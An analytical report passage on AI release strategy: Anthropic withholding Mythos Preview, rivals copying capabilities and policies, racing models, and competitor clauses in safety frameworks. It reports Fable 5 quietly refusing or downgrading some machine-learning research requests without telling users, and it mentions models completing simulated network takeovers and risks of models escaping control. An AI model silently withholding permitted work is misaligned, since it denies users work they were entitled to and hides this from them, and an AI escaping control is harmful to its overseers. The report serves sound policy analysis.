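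Within days, OpenAI took up the argument in a note to investors, saying that it had added computing capacity faster than Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). The Edge Singapore reports that OpenAI also cited Thompson's suggestion that a shortage might have influenced the Mythos decision. OpenAI had an interest in this explanation because it was trying to persuade the same investors that its expensive data centres were worth the money.

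Anthropic's own words are better evidence. Before the launch, the company accidentally published a draft blog post about Mythos. The draft called the model "very expensive" to serve and said that Anthropic would have to make it "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Nobody had yet accused the company of disguising a shortage, so it had no reason to exaggerate or minimize the problem. The Information also reported that Anthropic's services had become less reliable as demand outgrew its servers. In May, Amodei told developers that growth had overwhelmed the company and increased its need for computing power, according to a press report quoted in Parekh's *AI*.

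A third group saw the restriction as marketing. Axios reported that Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai describes the decision as part of a longer effort to build a story about safety that strengthens Anthropic's market position. It connects this effort to the company's defence contracts, cybersecurity work and lobbying.

*Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said safety was its only motive for withholding the model. One decision can prevent harm, save chips and attract attention, so these explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

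Outside tests showed that the danger Anthropic warned of was real. WaveSpeedAI notes that the AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a full network takeover, and Mozilla's repairs to Firefox showed that the model could find real flaws. Lee reports, however, that other outside analysis made the advance look less fearsome than Anthropic had suggested. By May, GPT-5.5 had also come close to Mythos in the institute's tests, so Mythos was not alone in posing the danger for long. None of this rules out a marketing motive, since a true warning can attract as much attention as a false one.

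Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with blocks on some high-risk cybersecurity requests. A chip shortage could explain why customers had to wait until June, but it cannot explain the blocks, because those requests need no more computing power than other work. OpenAI also reserved its most permissive cybersecurity models for vetted users, even though it had just told investors that it had plenty of capacity.

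The partner programme is weak evidence that Anthropic had enough chips. Its usage credits of up to $100 million were worth about two days of revenue, as Anthropic's annualised sales had reached $19 billion by the end of February, according to The Information. Serving some 50 organisations also takes far less hardware than serving the public.

The evidence best fits a decision driven by both danger and limited capacity. The danger probably justified limiting the model's use in cybersecurity, and the cost of running it would probably have delayed general release anyway. The April decision therefore cost Anthropic less than the headlines implied, and it is weak evidence of how the company would behave if caution were expensive. The blocks on Fable 5 are somewhat better evidence, because by then Anthropic was turning down requests it had the capacity to answer. But it could still recover part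 of the lost revenue by selling the less restricted Mythos 5 to approved customers.

### Customers, officials, investors and rivals

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points out that companies may assess the costs of a signal differently from governments and may send signals unintentionally. With Mythos, each audience also wanted to know something different.

To a customer deciding whether to rely on a product, such as a bank choosing a supplier, a restriction may suggest that the developer takes security seriously, but it may also suggest that the developer will withhold the next model too. Hidden restrictions are worse for trust, because they can't reassure anyone and people who discover them may wonder what else the company is hiding. According to *Behold Mythos!*, when Anthropic released Fable 5, the model performed less well on some machine-learning research and users weren't told.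 Developers and researchers objected angrily, and Anthropic agreed to notify users whenever it refused such a request or passed it to a weaker model.

After Anthropic's warning, officials in Washington worried more about the model than about its developer's character. Their concern and the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggest that a developer that tries to appear responsible by announcing a dangerous capability may attract more supervision than one that says nothing.

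Investors had to judge what the restriction meant for Anthropic's future revenue. Anthropic could start selling the model whenever it was ready if it had chosen to wait, but it might lose customers to OpenAI if it lacked chips, as OpenAI suggested in its note. The Next Web reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, and published a paper four days later calling for a coordinated slowdown. Investors could see the paper as evidence that Anthropic was acting on principle, as a risk to growth, or as an attempt to hold back competitors.

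Rival developers had reason to dispute Anthropic's motives, since any trust it gained might hurt them. Altman's accusation is therefore weak evidence about whether the restriction was sincere. Praise from Glasswing partners is also weak evidence, since they benefited from having the model early.

### How outsiders could check

Independent tests can show whether a withheld model is as dangerous as its developer claims. They work best when the evaluators choose the tests and publish the results, and some evaluators may need to work inside the company to see enough to judge the claim. But the tests have limits. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have used it. Evaluators also can't safely publish details of software flaws that haven't been fixed.

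The independence of the people who vet a model matters as much as their skill. The American think tank Third Way argues in *Check Before Launch* that vetting helps customers and the public only if the decision rests on evidence about the model. They learn nothing about safety from an approval that depends on the developer's relationship with the White House.

Commitments made in advance would help outsiders judge a developer's motive for withholding a model. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* quotes the Mythos system card as saying that the decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Outsiders therefore had no rule to check the decision against. A developer that acts at its own discretion can choose to be cautious when it has little to lose, although some readers may find a voluntary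 restriction more impressive than a compulsory one.

A developer could make a stronger commitment by naming, before training begins, the test results that would trigger a restriction and the safeguards that would end it. It would have to withhold a dangerous model even when it had idle chips and eager customers, and release the model once the safeguards passed, even if withholding it still brought useful publicity. In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit, in terms outsiders could understand, to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. The Mythos decision shows that such rules can leave the most closely watched choices to the company's judgement.

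Outsiders would also need to know what a restriction costs the developer. An independent auditor could examine how much spare computing capacity the developer had and how much revenue it had expected from a full release, then publish a conclusion without revealing trade secrets. In the earlier example, the observer saw a 40% chance of a chip shortage, so the decision to withhold raised their confidence that the developer was cautious to 71%. If an audit reduced the chance of a shortage to 5%, the same decision would raise that confidence to about 95%.

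## How rivals copy capabilities and release policies

Rival developers can learn from a model they aren't allowed to use. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, OpenAI and Google could still read about its capabilities and how Anthropic had decided to handle it. A rival can build a model with similar capabilities, give access in a similar way, or do both.

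### What rivals learn from an announcement

Developers have more ideas than they can afford to test. When one announces that an idea works, trying it becomes less risky for others, even if the developer doesn't let anybody use its model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival could spend $100 million on an approach that would be worth $250 million if it succeeded. If the rival thinks it has a 30% chance, it expects to lose $25 million and spends the money elsewhere. Once a competitor announces a success, the rival might put its chance at 80% and expect to gain $100 million. Even if coming second reduced the value of success to $150 million, the rival would expect to gain $20 million.

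How much time the rival saves depends on what else it learns. Test scores give it only a target, while a technical paper may narrow its search to one design. A rival with hosted access can measure the model or train its own on the outputs (distillation), and published weights spare it most of the work. Announcing a model without releasing it can therefore still speed rivals up, though less than a release would, and hardly at all if they were already working on the same thing.

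A rival can copy a release policy without doing any research. It may do so because it agrees with the reasons, wants the same reputation, or finds that customers and officials now expect it. Once one developer restricts a model, others can lose fewer customers by doing the same, because those customers have fewer alternatives. Pressure to match rivals can also favour openness, and OpenAI's return to open weights after DeepSeek-R1 may be an example. Some developers do the opposite of a rival. After OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private, groups such as EleutherAI and BigScience trained large language models and published the weights.

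### A leader's margin for caution

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), considered what would happen if developers published their code, algorithms and scientific ideas as they produced them. They would all have the same methods and would differ only in computing power and data. More developers would be close to the leader, and the lead would be smaller.

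Bostrom thinks a leading developer may need its lead in order to be cautious in two ways. It may have to pause, because some safety work can only begin once the rest of the system is finished. If that work takes six months, as in his example, a developer with a one-year lead would still be six months ahead afterward, but one with a three-month lead would be three months behind. The leader may also have to accept a weaker product, for example if a safe version of the AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If competitors are close, either choice could let a less careful developer take the lead.

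Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would do so would be 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty.

Bostrom also gives reasons for openness. Outsiders can help make a system safe only if they can study it, and their help may be more valuable for safety than for capabilities. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their AI can do but less about whether it is safe, so they more easily fool themselves about safety. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and rivals who expect to share in those benefits have less reason to rush.

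He therefore treats different kinds of openness separately. He favours sharing safety techniques and being open about goals. He worries more about publishing code and scientific ideas, at least when very advanced AI is close. Publishing them long before then matters less, because they will probably have spread anyway. Openness about capabilities, such as announcing a powerful model while withholding its weights, helps governments and the public prepare but may intensify the race.

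Bostrom calls his conclusions tentative, and he writes mainly about superintelligent AI, which might give the winner of the race lasting power. The argument also assumes that the leader would use its lead to take precautions. If it instead used the time to make its model more capable, a larger lead would not improve safety.

### A race in which knowledge adds danger

A mathematical model shows why openness about capabilities might be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

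Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e equals 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is high, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when μ is low.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same level of safety. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of finishing first by ε/μ. Finishing first instead of a rival is worth se to the team, so it expects to gain εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

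s = μ / (en),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more.

Now suppose that every team knows every capability. The leader has an advantage, Δ, over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so it can expect at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The leader can therefore avoid tempting the runner-up only if its own safety is no higher than

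s = Δ / e.

This puts Bostrom's margin for caution into a formula. With e equal to 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A leader that is at least 1 ahead can be completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues work out a third case, in which each team knows only its own capability. The table shows the results of their formulas for four sets of values.

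| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, the safest case is always the one where teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, but a team that doesn't know where it stands has no particular reason to take them. When teams know only their own capabilities, the winner takes large risks only if all the teams are weak. When they know every team's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which can easily happen even when both are strong. This is why full knowledge is much more dangerous in the second row. In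 the third row, low enmity and a narrow range of capability make full knowledge safer than knowing only one's own capabilities.

Rivals learn about the leader from an announcement, and sometimes about their own position too, because a team that knows which method worked can better judge how close it is to the same result. Armstrong and colleagues described this uncertainty about a team's own position when they wrote that AI developers knew their staff and resources but not how hard the problem would be.

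The model leaves out much of what happens when companies release products. It assumes a single race with one winner, in which each team chooses its level of safety once, but a real company that comes second can still sell its AI system and try again the next year. Each team's capability is fixed and independent of the others', so an announcement cannot help a rival catch up. In the model, safety always slows a team down and never attracts customers. All teams dislike each other equally, and any information they have about each other is exact, although real announcements may exaggerate. Armstrong and colleagues suggest relaxing some of these assumptions and point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

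Nobody has measured μ or e for real developers, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate any actual risk. The model gives a developer a reason to think before publicising test scores, but the developer has to weigh that against the need to warn defenders and governments.

### GPT-2 and its copies

GPT-2 is an unusually well-documented case of rivals copying both a capability and a release policy. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The model could continue an opening with coherent paragraphs, though it usually needed a few tries and did badly on highly technical subjects. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and phishing. It published a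 technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first, while the field discussed the consequences. Its announcement also revealed much of the method. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its previous model, with more than ten times the parameters and data, so other teams knew they could build a similar model with more computing power and text.

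In May 2019, OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" and published a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. It released a version with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits. In the meantime, OpenAI gave the larger versions to research partners. It published the May version partly because many others could already train something similar.

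By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model. Some developers also copied OpenAI's release policy. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face explicitly adopted a similar staged approach, as did the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI with their GROVER model. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, explaining that this matched the public versions of GROVER and GPT-2. This is strong evidence of imitation, because 345 million parameters is not a natural boundary between safe and dangerous models. Nvidia trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as OpenAI's.

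Connor Leahy, a researcher working on his own, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in about a week and then decided not to release it. His post *Addendum* reports that the copy was much weaker than the original, although he had used at least as much hardware. On one standard test of word prediction, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his model scored 109. He doubted that it was as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had published. But he thought that somebody could use it as a shortcut to a better model, and that releasing it would undermine his argument for caution.

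Leahy's result also shows that rivals can fail to match a capability even when they know it is possible and roughly how it was achieved. The two master's students at Brown University had more success. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how the students, who had never worked on language models, adapted GROVER's code and trained a full-size model with about $50,000 of cloud computing. It performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried, and they published its weights before OpenAI published GPT-2's. GROVER's creators had followed OpenAI's cautious approach to releasing their own largest models, but their code helped others abandon that approach.

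Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that they were replicating the largest GPT-2 model because OpenAI had not released it, and that others needed such a model to build on and to detect machine-written text. They would have had little reason to spend the money if OpenAI had published the weights in February. The announcement's effect on larger companies is harder to judge. OpenAI noted at the time that others had already suggested that more data and computing would improve language models, so some of these companies might have trained similar models anyway.

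When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no sign that they had used it that way. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. A Cornell University survey also reassured OpenAI, because readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the version released in August.

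These findings do not show that the delay prevented misuse. Anyone could download the August version and the Brown copy, and OpenAI had no strong evidence that people were misusing those either. A more likely explanation for the lack of evidence is that the text wasn't yet reliable enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the output improved, and admitted that it could not see every threat. By November, other developers had also released larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

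### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Seven years later, the leading developers were releasing much more dangerous capabilities within weeks of each other. The table includes OpenAI's existing access programme because it affects how much of the later sequence can count as imitation.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | Launches Trusted Access for Cyber for vetted defenders |
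| 7 April | Anthropic | Announces Mythos Preview and limits it to selected partners |
| 14 April | OpenAI | Gives GPT-5.4-Cyber to the top tier of its access programme |
| 23 April | OpenAI | Releases GPT-5.5 |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Puts Fable 5 on general sale, with some cybersecurity requests blocked |
| 30 September | Google | Gives Gemini 4 Argon to vetted organisations |

In AISI's first evaluation of Mythos Preview on the 32-step simulated network attack, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Early accounts of the GPT-5.5 evaluation, such as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, reported 2 successes in 10 attempts for that model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 in 10, which is the better figure to use because it is the institute's own later count.

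By then, AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete the institute's second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. So GPT-5.5 had matched the version of Mythos that AISI tested first, but the newer version did better. The gap between the newer version's 6 successes and GPT-5.5's 3 on the first simulation is weak evidence of a difference in ability. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

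The models also score similarly on shorter tests. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. When AISI limited how much text each model could process, Mythos Preview always solved the six longest tasks and GPT-5.5 always solved five of them. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time. The tests can no longer separate such models well, and the simulated networks have no active defences, so neither result shows how the models would perform against a well-protected company.

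### Whether the later releases were copies

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The announcement may have affected the release date, but it almost certainly did not lead OpenAI to develop the capability, because OpenAI could hardly have trained and tested a comparable model in that time.

The two companies probably got similar results because both were improving their models' general programming ability and autonomy. AISI thinks that skill in cyberattacks increasingly comes as a by-product of those improvements, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Every leading developer wants them, whether or not it cares about cybersecurity. In February, before either model appeared, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that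 trend.

Secrecy may not give a leader much time to be careful. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the weights of its best models, yet OpenAI released GPT-5.5 little more than two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic's private lead may have been longer, since Amodei says it held Mythos back for four months, but OpenAI may also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4-Cyber is a better candidate for policy imitation. It looks like a response to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which launched a week earlier. A week chosen at random from the first half of the year would have had about a 4% chance of being that one. But AI companies make so many announcements that some rival will announce something within a week after almost any launch.

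OpenAI could not have taken the basic idea from Project Glasswing, because Trusted Access for Cyber had been running since February. It may also have been preparing GPT-5.4-Cyber for some time. At most, the dates suggest that Mythos influenced when OpenAI expanded the programme. Records of when OpenAI decided on the expansion and what it changed after 7 April would settle the question, but they are not public.

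OpenAI did not copy Anthropic's restriction when it released GPT-5.5. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted in May that the model was generally available, and that a smaller, cheaper model could do as well with more help from its user. OpenAI restricted only its more permissive cybersecurity versions. A developer can therefore match a rival's capability within weeks without adopting the rival's restrictions.

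Epoch AI reports that sceptics used GPT-5.5 to argue against Anthropic, because it equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and yet its launch led to no catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped attackers, or attackers may have needed more time to learn what the model could do. Glasswing's members had also begun repairing their software before GPT-5.5 launched, though they had had only 16 days to do so.

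Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 in June was closer to OpenAI's than to its own policy in April. Here too the resemblance doesn't prove imitation, because Anthropic may have decided in advance to release a model of this class once it had built the blocks and had enough computing capacity. But by then customers could buy a comparable model from OpenAI, which made it more expensive for Anthropic to keep waiting.

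Google had much more time to learn from the others. It released Gemini 4 Argon 176 days after the Mythos announcement, and also began with vetted organisations. This resemblance is weaker evidence of copying than AI21's use of 345 million parameters, because any company that wants to keep a powerful model away from attackers will think of vetting its customers, and security companies have shared sensitive information with selected partners for decades.

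Google also faced pressures that had built up since April, including the US government's interventions over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June and the Hugging Face break-in in July. These would have given it reason to start with a small group of approved users even if it had no interest in its rivals' policies. It might also have wanted to test demand before committing its chips to a general release.

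Paying customers waited only about two weeks for Argon, whereas the public waited two months for Fable 5. Two weeks is enough time to find faults in a new product and reassure officials, but barely enough to write an average patch, let alone get users to install it. If Google did copy Anthropic, it copied the vetting but did not give defenders the long head start they would need.

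## When a rival's weaker safeguards justify lowering one's own

A criminal who hit Fable 5's cybersecurity blocks in June 2026 could try GPT-5.5 or an open model whose safeguards someone had removed. If either worked as well, the blocks protected nobody, and Anthropic's honest customers still faced refusals.

Several developers include a competitor clause in their safety frameworks, the published rules they use to match safeguards to a model's measured capabilities. The clause lets a developer weaken its safeguards if a rival has a similar model with weaker ones.

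Imagine that 100 criminals want a model to write malicious software, and one developer's safeguards stop 90 of them. If all 90 then get the same help from a rival's model, the safeguards have prevented nothing. If only 30 do, the safeguards have prevented 60 attacks, and removing them would be a serious mistake. The rival's model is the same in both cases, so the developer needs to know how many criminals would switch to it, not just that its safeguards are weaker.

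### What the clauses allowed

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for GovAI, a research institute in London, reviews the clauses in AI developers' safety frameworks that refer to risk relative to competitors. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six had included such clauses: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

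Amazon compared its models with publicly available research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models. Microsoft explicitly mentioned open-weight models. Under Meta's definition, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a particular catastrophe would not happen without it. Taken literally, this means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would count as critical, since attackers without one could use the other.

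The table compares the clauses of the other three companies as they stood at the time of the review.

| | Anthropic (May 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | A rival develops or releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Public models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
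| Proof needed | Not stated | Rigorous confirmation | Not stated |
| Limit on added risk | The company's own contribution would be small | No meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm | Not stated |
| Lowest level allowed | Not stated | Still more protective than the rival | Not stated |
| Public duties | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Acknowledge the change and share information to support it | Not stated |

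OpenAI set the strictest conditions. Google DeepMind's clause, unlike the others, covered only security levels, which concern the theft of a model's weights.

Clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards when a rival's are weaker became broader and more common. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. It adopted broader wording in October 2024. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause, but both companies added one within about six months of Anthropic's change.

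Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By that account, a close rival is now reason enough for Anthropic to continue, even if the rival's safeguards are good. Axios reported in August that, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would also rewrite its safety rules.

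Relaxing safeguards because a rival's are weaker would seem strange in most industries. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators compare new systems with existing ones, but require the new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let a company compare its models with open ones when deciding how well to secure them. It is less clear whether a company may use the same comparison to relax safeguards against other kinds of harm.

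### Three judgments about a rival

To use a competitor clause properly, a developer has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little to the total risk.

Developers have difficulty measuring even their own models' capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it had not yet established whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. It cautiously assumed that the model might be dangerous. Under a competitor clause, the same assumption about a rival's model becomes a reason to weaken safeguards. The rival's own publications may not show whether its model is dangerous, since they may contain exaggerated claims or rely on tests that cannot be compared.

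Testing a rival's model directly is a better way to judge its safeguards. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests on each other's public models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, they had relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore revealed more about the models than about how well they were protected in public use. They also dated quickly, because both companies had released newer models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, by the time they published.

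A rival's safeguards are harder to assess than its capabilities. The rival may keep some of them confidential, and others, such as measures taken before release, may not show in the model's answers. Two companies can also achieve the same protection by different methods, so a developer that looks only for its own method may conclude that the rival has no such protection. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work. Commercial pressure will tend to make a developer underrate its rival's safeguards and overrate its own.

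The third judgment depends on the kind of harm. Deliberate misuse stays at the same level only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from having both. Many of the criminals in the earlier example might not know that a less famous model would help them. Others might find an open model too difficult to run. And if one model is better at finding flaws and the other at exploiting them, an attacker can do more with both than with either alone.

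The substitution argument doesn't apply to accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the people at risk are its users. If a second company with ten million users removes its safeguards, it exposes another ten million people, whatever the first company has done. The same is true of loss of control over a model. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and two escaped models might also help each other. Yet OpenAI's clause applied to every category of risk in its framework.

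### How small increases add up

Even accurate judgments can lead to a bad result, because small increases in risk add up, as they do across successive open releases. If ten developers lower their safeguards one after another, and each raises the total risk by 5%, the risk ends up about 63% higher than it was at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

The increases go unnoticed because each developer compares the risk after its decision with the risk just before it. A fixed baseline would reveal them. If the industry agreed that risk must never rise more than 20% above its level in a given year, the fourth developer to raise it by 5% would break the limit, since 1.05⁴ is about 1.22. That developer could fairly object that it had added no more than each of the first three, so someone would also have to decide how much each developer may add. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers,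 warned of "risk creep" in June 2025 and suggested that companies harmonise their practices. Four months later it was still unclear what those practices should be, according to Williams and colleagues.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would help if every developer made it and judged the others correctly. The least protective developer could then never use the clause to lower its safeguards, because it would have no weaker rival to cite. The others might lower their safeguards towards its level but would stop just above it.

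Even if developers lower their safeguards only to just above a rival's, errors in judging the rival can drive both levels down. Suppose two developers' safeguards both score 100 on some scale of protection, and each developer underestimates the other's by a tenth. The first believes its rival is at 90 and cuts its own safeguards to just above that. The second then estimates the first at 81 and cuts to just above 81. After ten cuts the latest level is about 35, although both have tried throughout to remain the more careful company. A newcomer with no safeguards would have a faster effect, since every other developer could immediately cite it to justify cuts.

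A court may also reject the reasoning of developers who rely on these clauses. Williams and colleagues compare these developers to the owners of five asbestos mines, all of which employed the same man. Exposure at any two of the mines was enough to cause his cancer, so each owner can argue that he would have fallen ill even without exposure at their mine. In some jurisdictions all five would be liable anyway. An AI company would have an even harder time defending itself, because by installing safeguards and later weakening them, it would have shown that it knew about the danger.

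### The most optimistic developer decides

Dangerous releases can happen even when developers don't react to each other and each wants to do the right thing. Each developer has to estimate whether a release would do more good than harm, and some estimates will be too favourable. If any developer can go ahead without the others' consent, the outcome depends on the most optimistic one, who is also the most likely to be wrong. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

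As with rivals that skip safeguards, the danger grows with the number of developers. If each of n developers independently releases a dangerous model with probability p, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1, this comes to about 0.41 for five developers and 0.65 for ten.

Real developers do not decide independently. They read the same research, hire from each other and sometimes use the same outside testers, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the shared evidence looks alarming half the time, and then nobody releases. The other half of the time it looks reassuring, and each developer has a 20% chance of releasing. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of ten developers releases is about 45%, down from 65% if they decided independently.

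Competitor clauses create a different kind of dependence between developers. If ten developers each had a 10% chance of making a dangerous release, independently of one another, they would make one such release on average. If the clauses led the other nine to follow the first release every time, the average would rise to 6.5, even though a first release would be no more likely.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that when several people can each act alone, each should give weight to what the others have decided. A developer that thinks a release is safe, but sees nine equally well-informed developers holding back, should suspect that it has missed something. This inference holds only if the others are holding back because they think the release is dangerous. A rival's restraint is not evidence about safety if the rival is short of chips or wants to protect its sales.

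With a shared rule, companies would not have to guess at each other's reasons. But in 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when to publish an advanced model's weights. One company could freely publish, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another thought too dangerous to release openly. They also noted that Meta had published its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

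### Matching a rival upwards

Amodei believes that competition can also raise standards, and calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

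Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will get them the job. He objects more to Anthropic encouraging others to race towards more powerful AI while also encouraging them to be careful. Amodei accepts that leading the field speeds it up, and that a company in second place can still influence the others, though less strongly. The case for staying in front therefore depends on how much more influence a company has in first place than in second, which Amodei does not measure.

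The history of safety frameworks fits both views. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and two years later at least twelve other organisations had one. But several of these allowed developers to relax their rules if a competitor did.

In a more recent example, imitation doesn't have to be inferred from dates, because the rival said publicly what it was matching. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside large banks. Altman replied that this was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step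 Plan*.

### What has become of the evaluator pledges

Anthropic first chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic was to pay for its work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture was therefore a poor choice by the standard a group of evaluators had argued for in an open letter, that nobody should assess a company with which they do other significant business.

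On 15 October, Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

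At the time, METR was the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic divides evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

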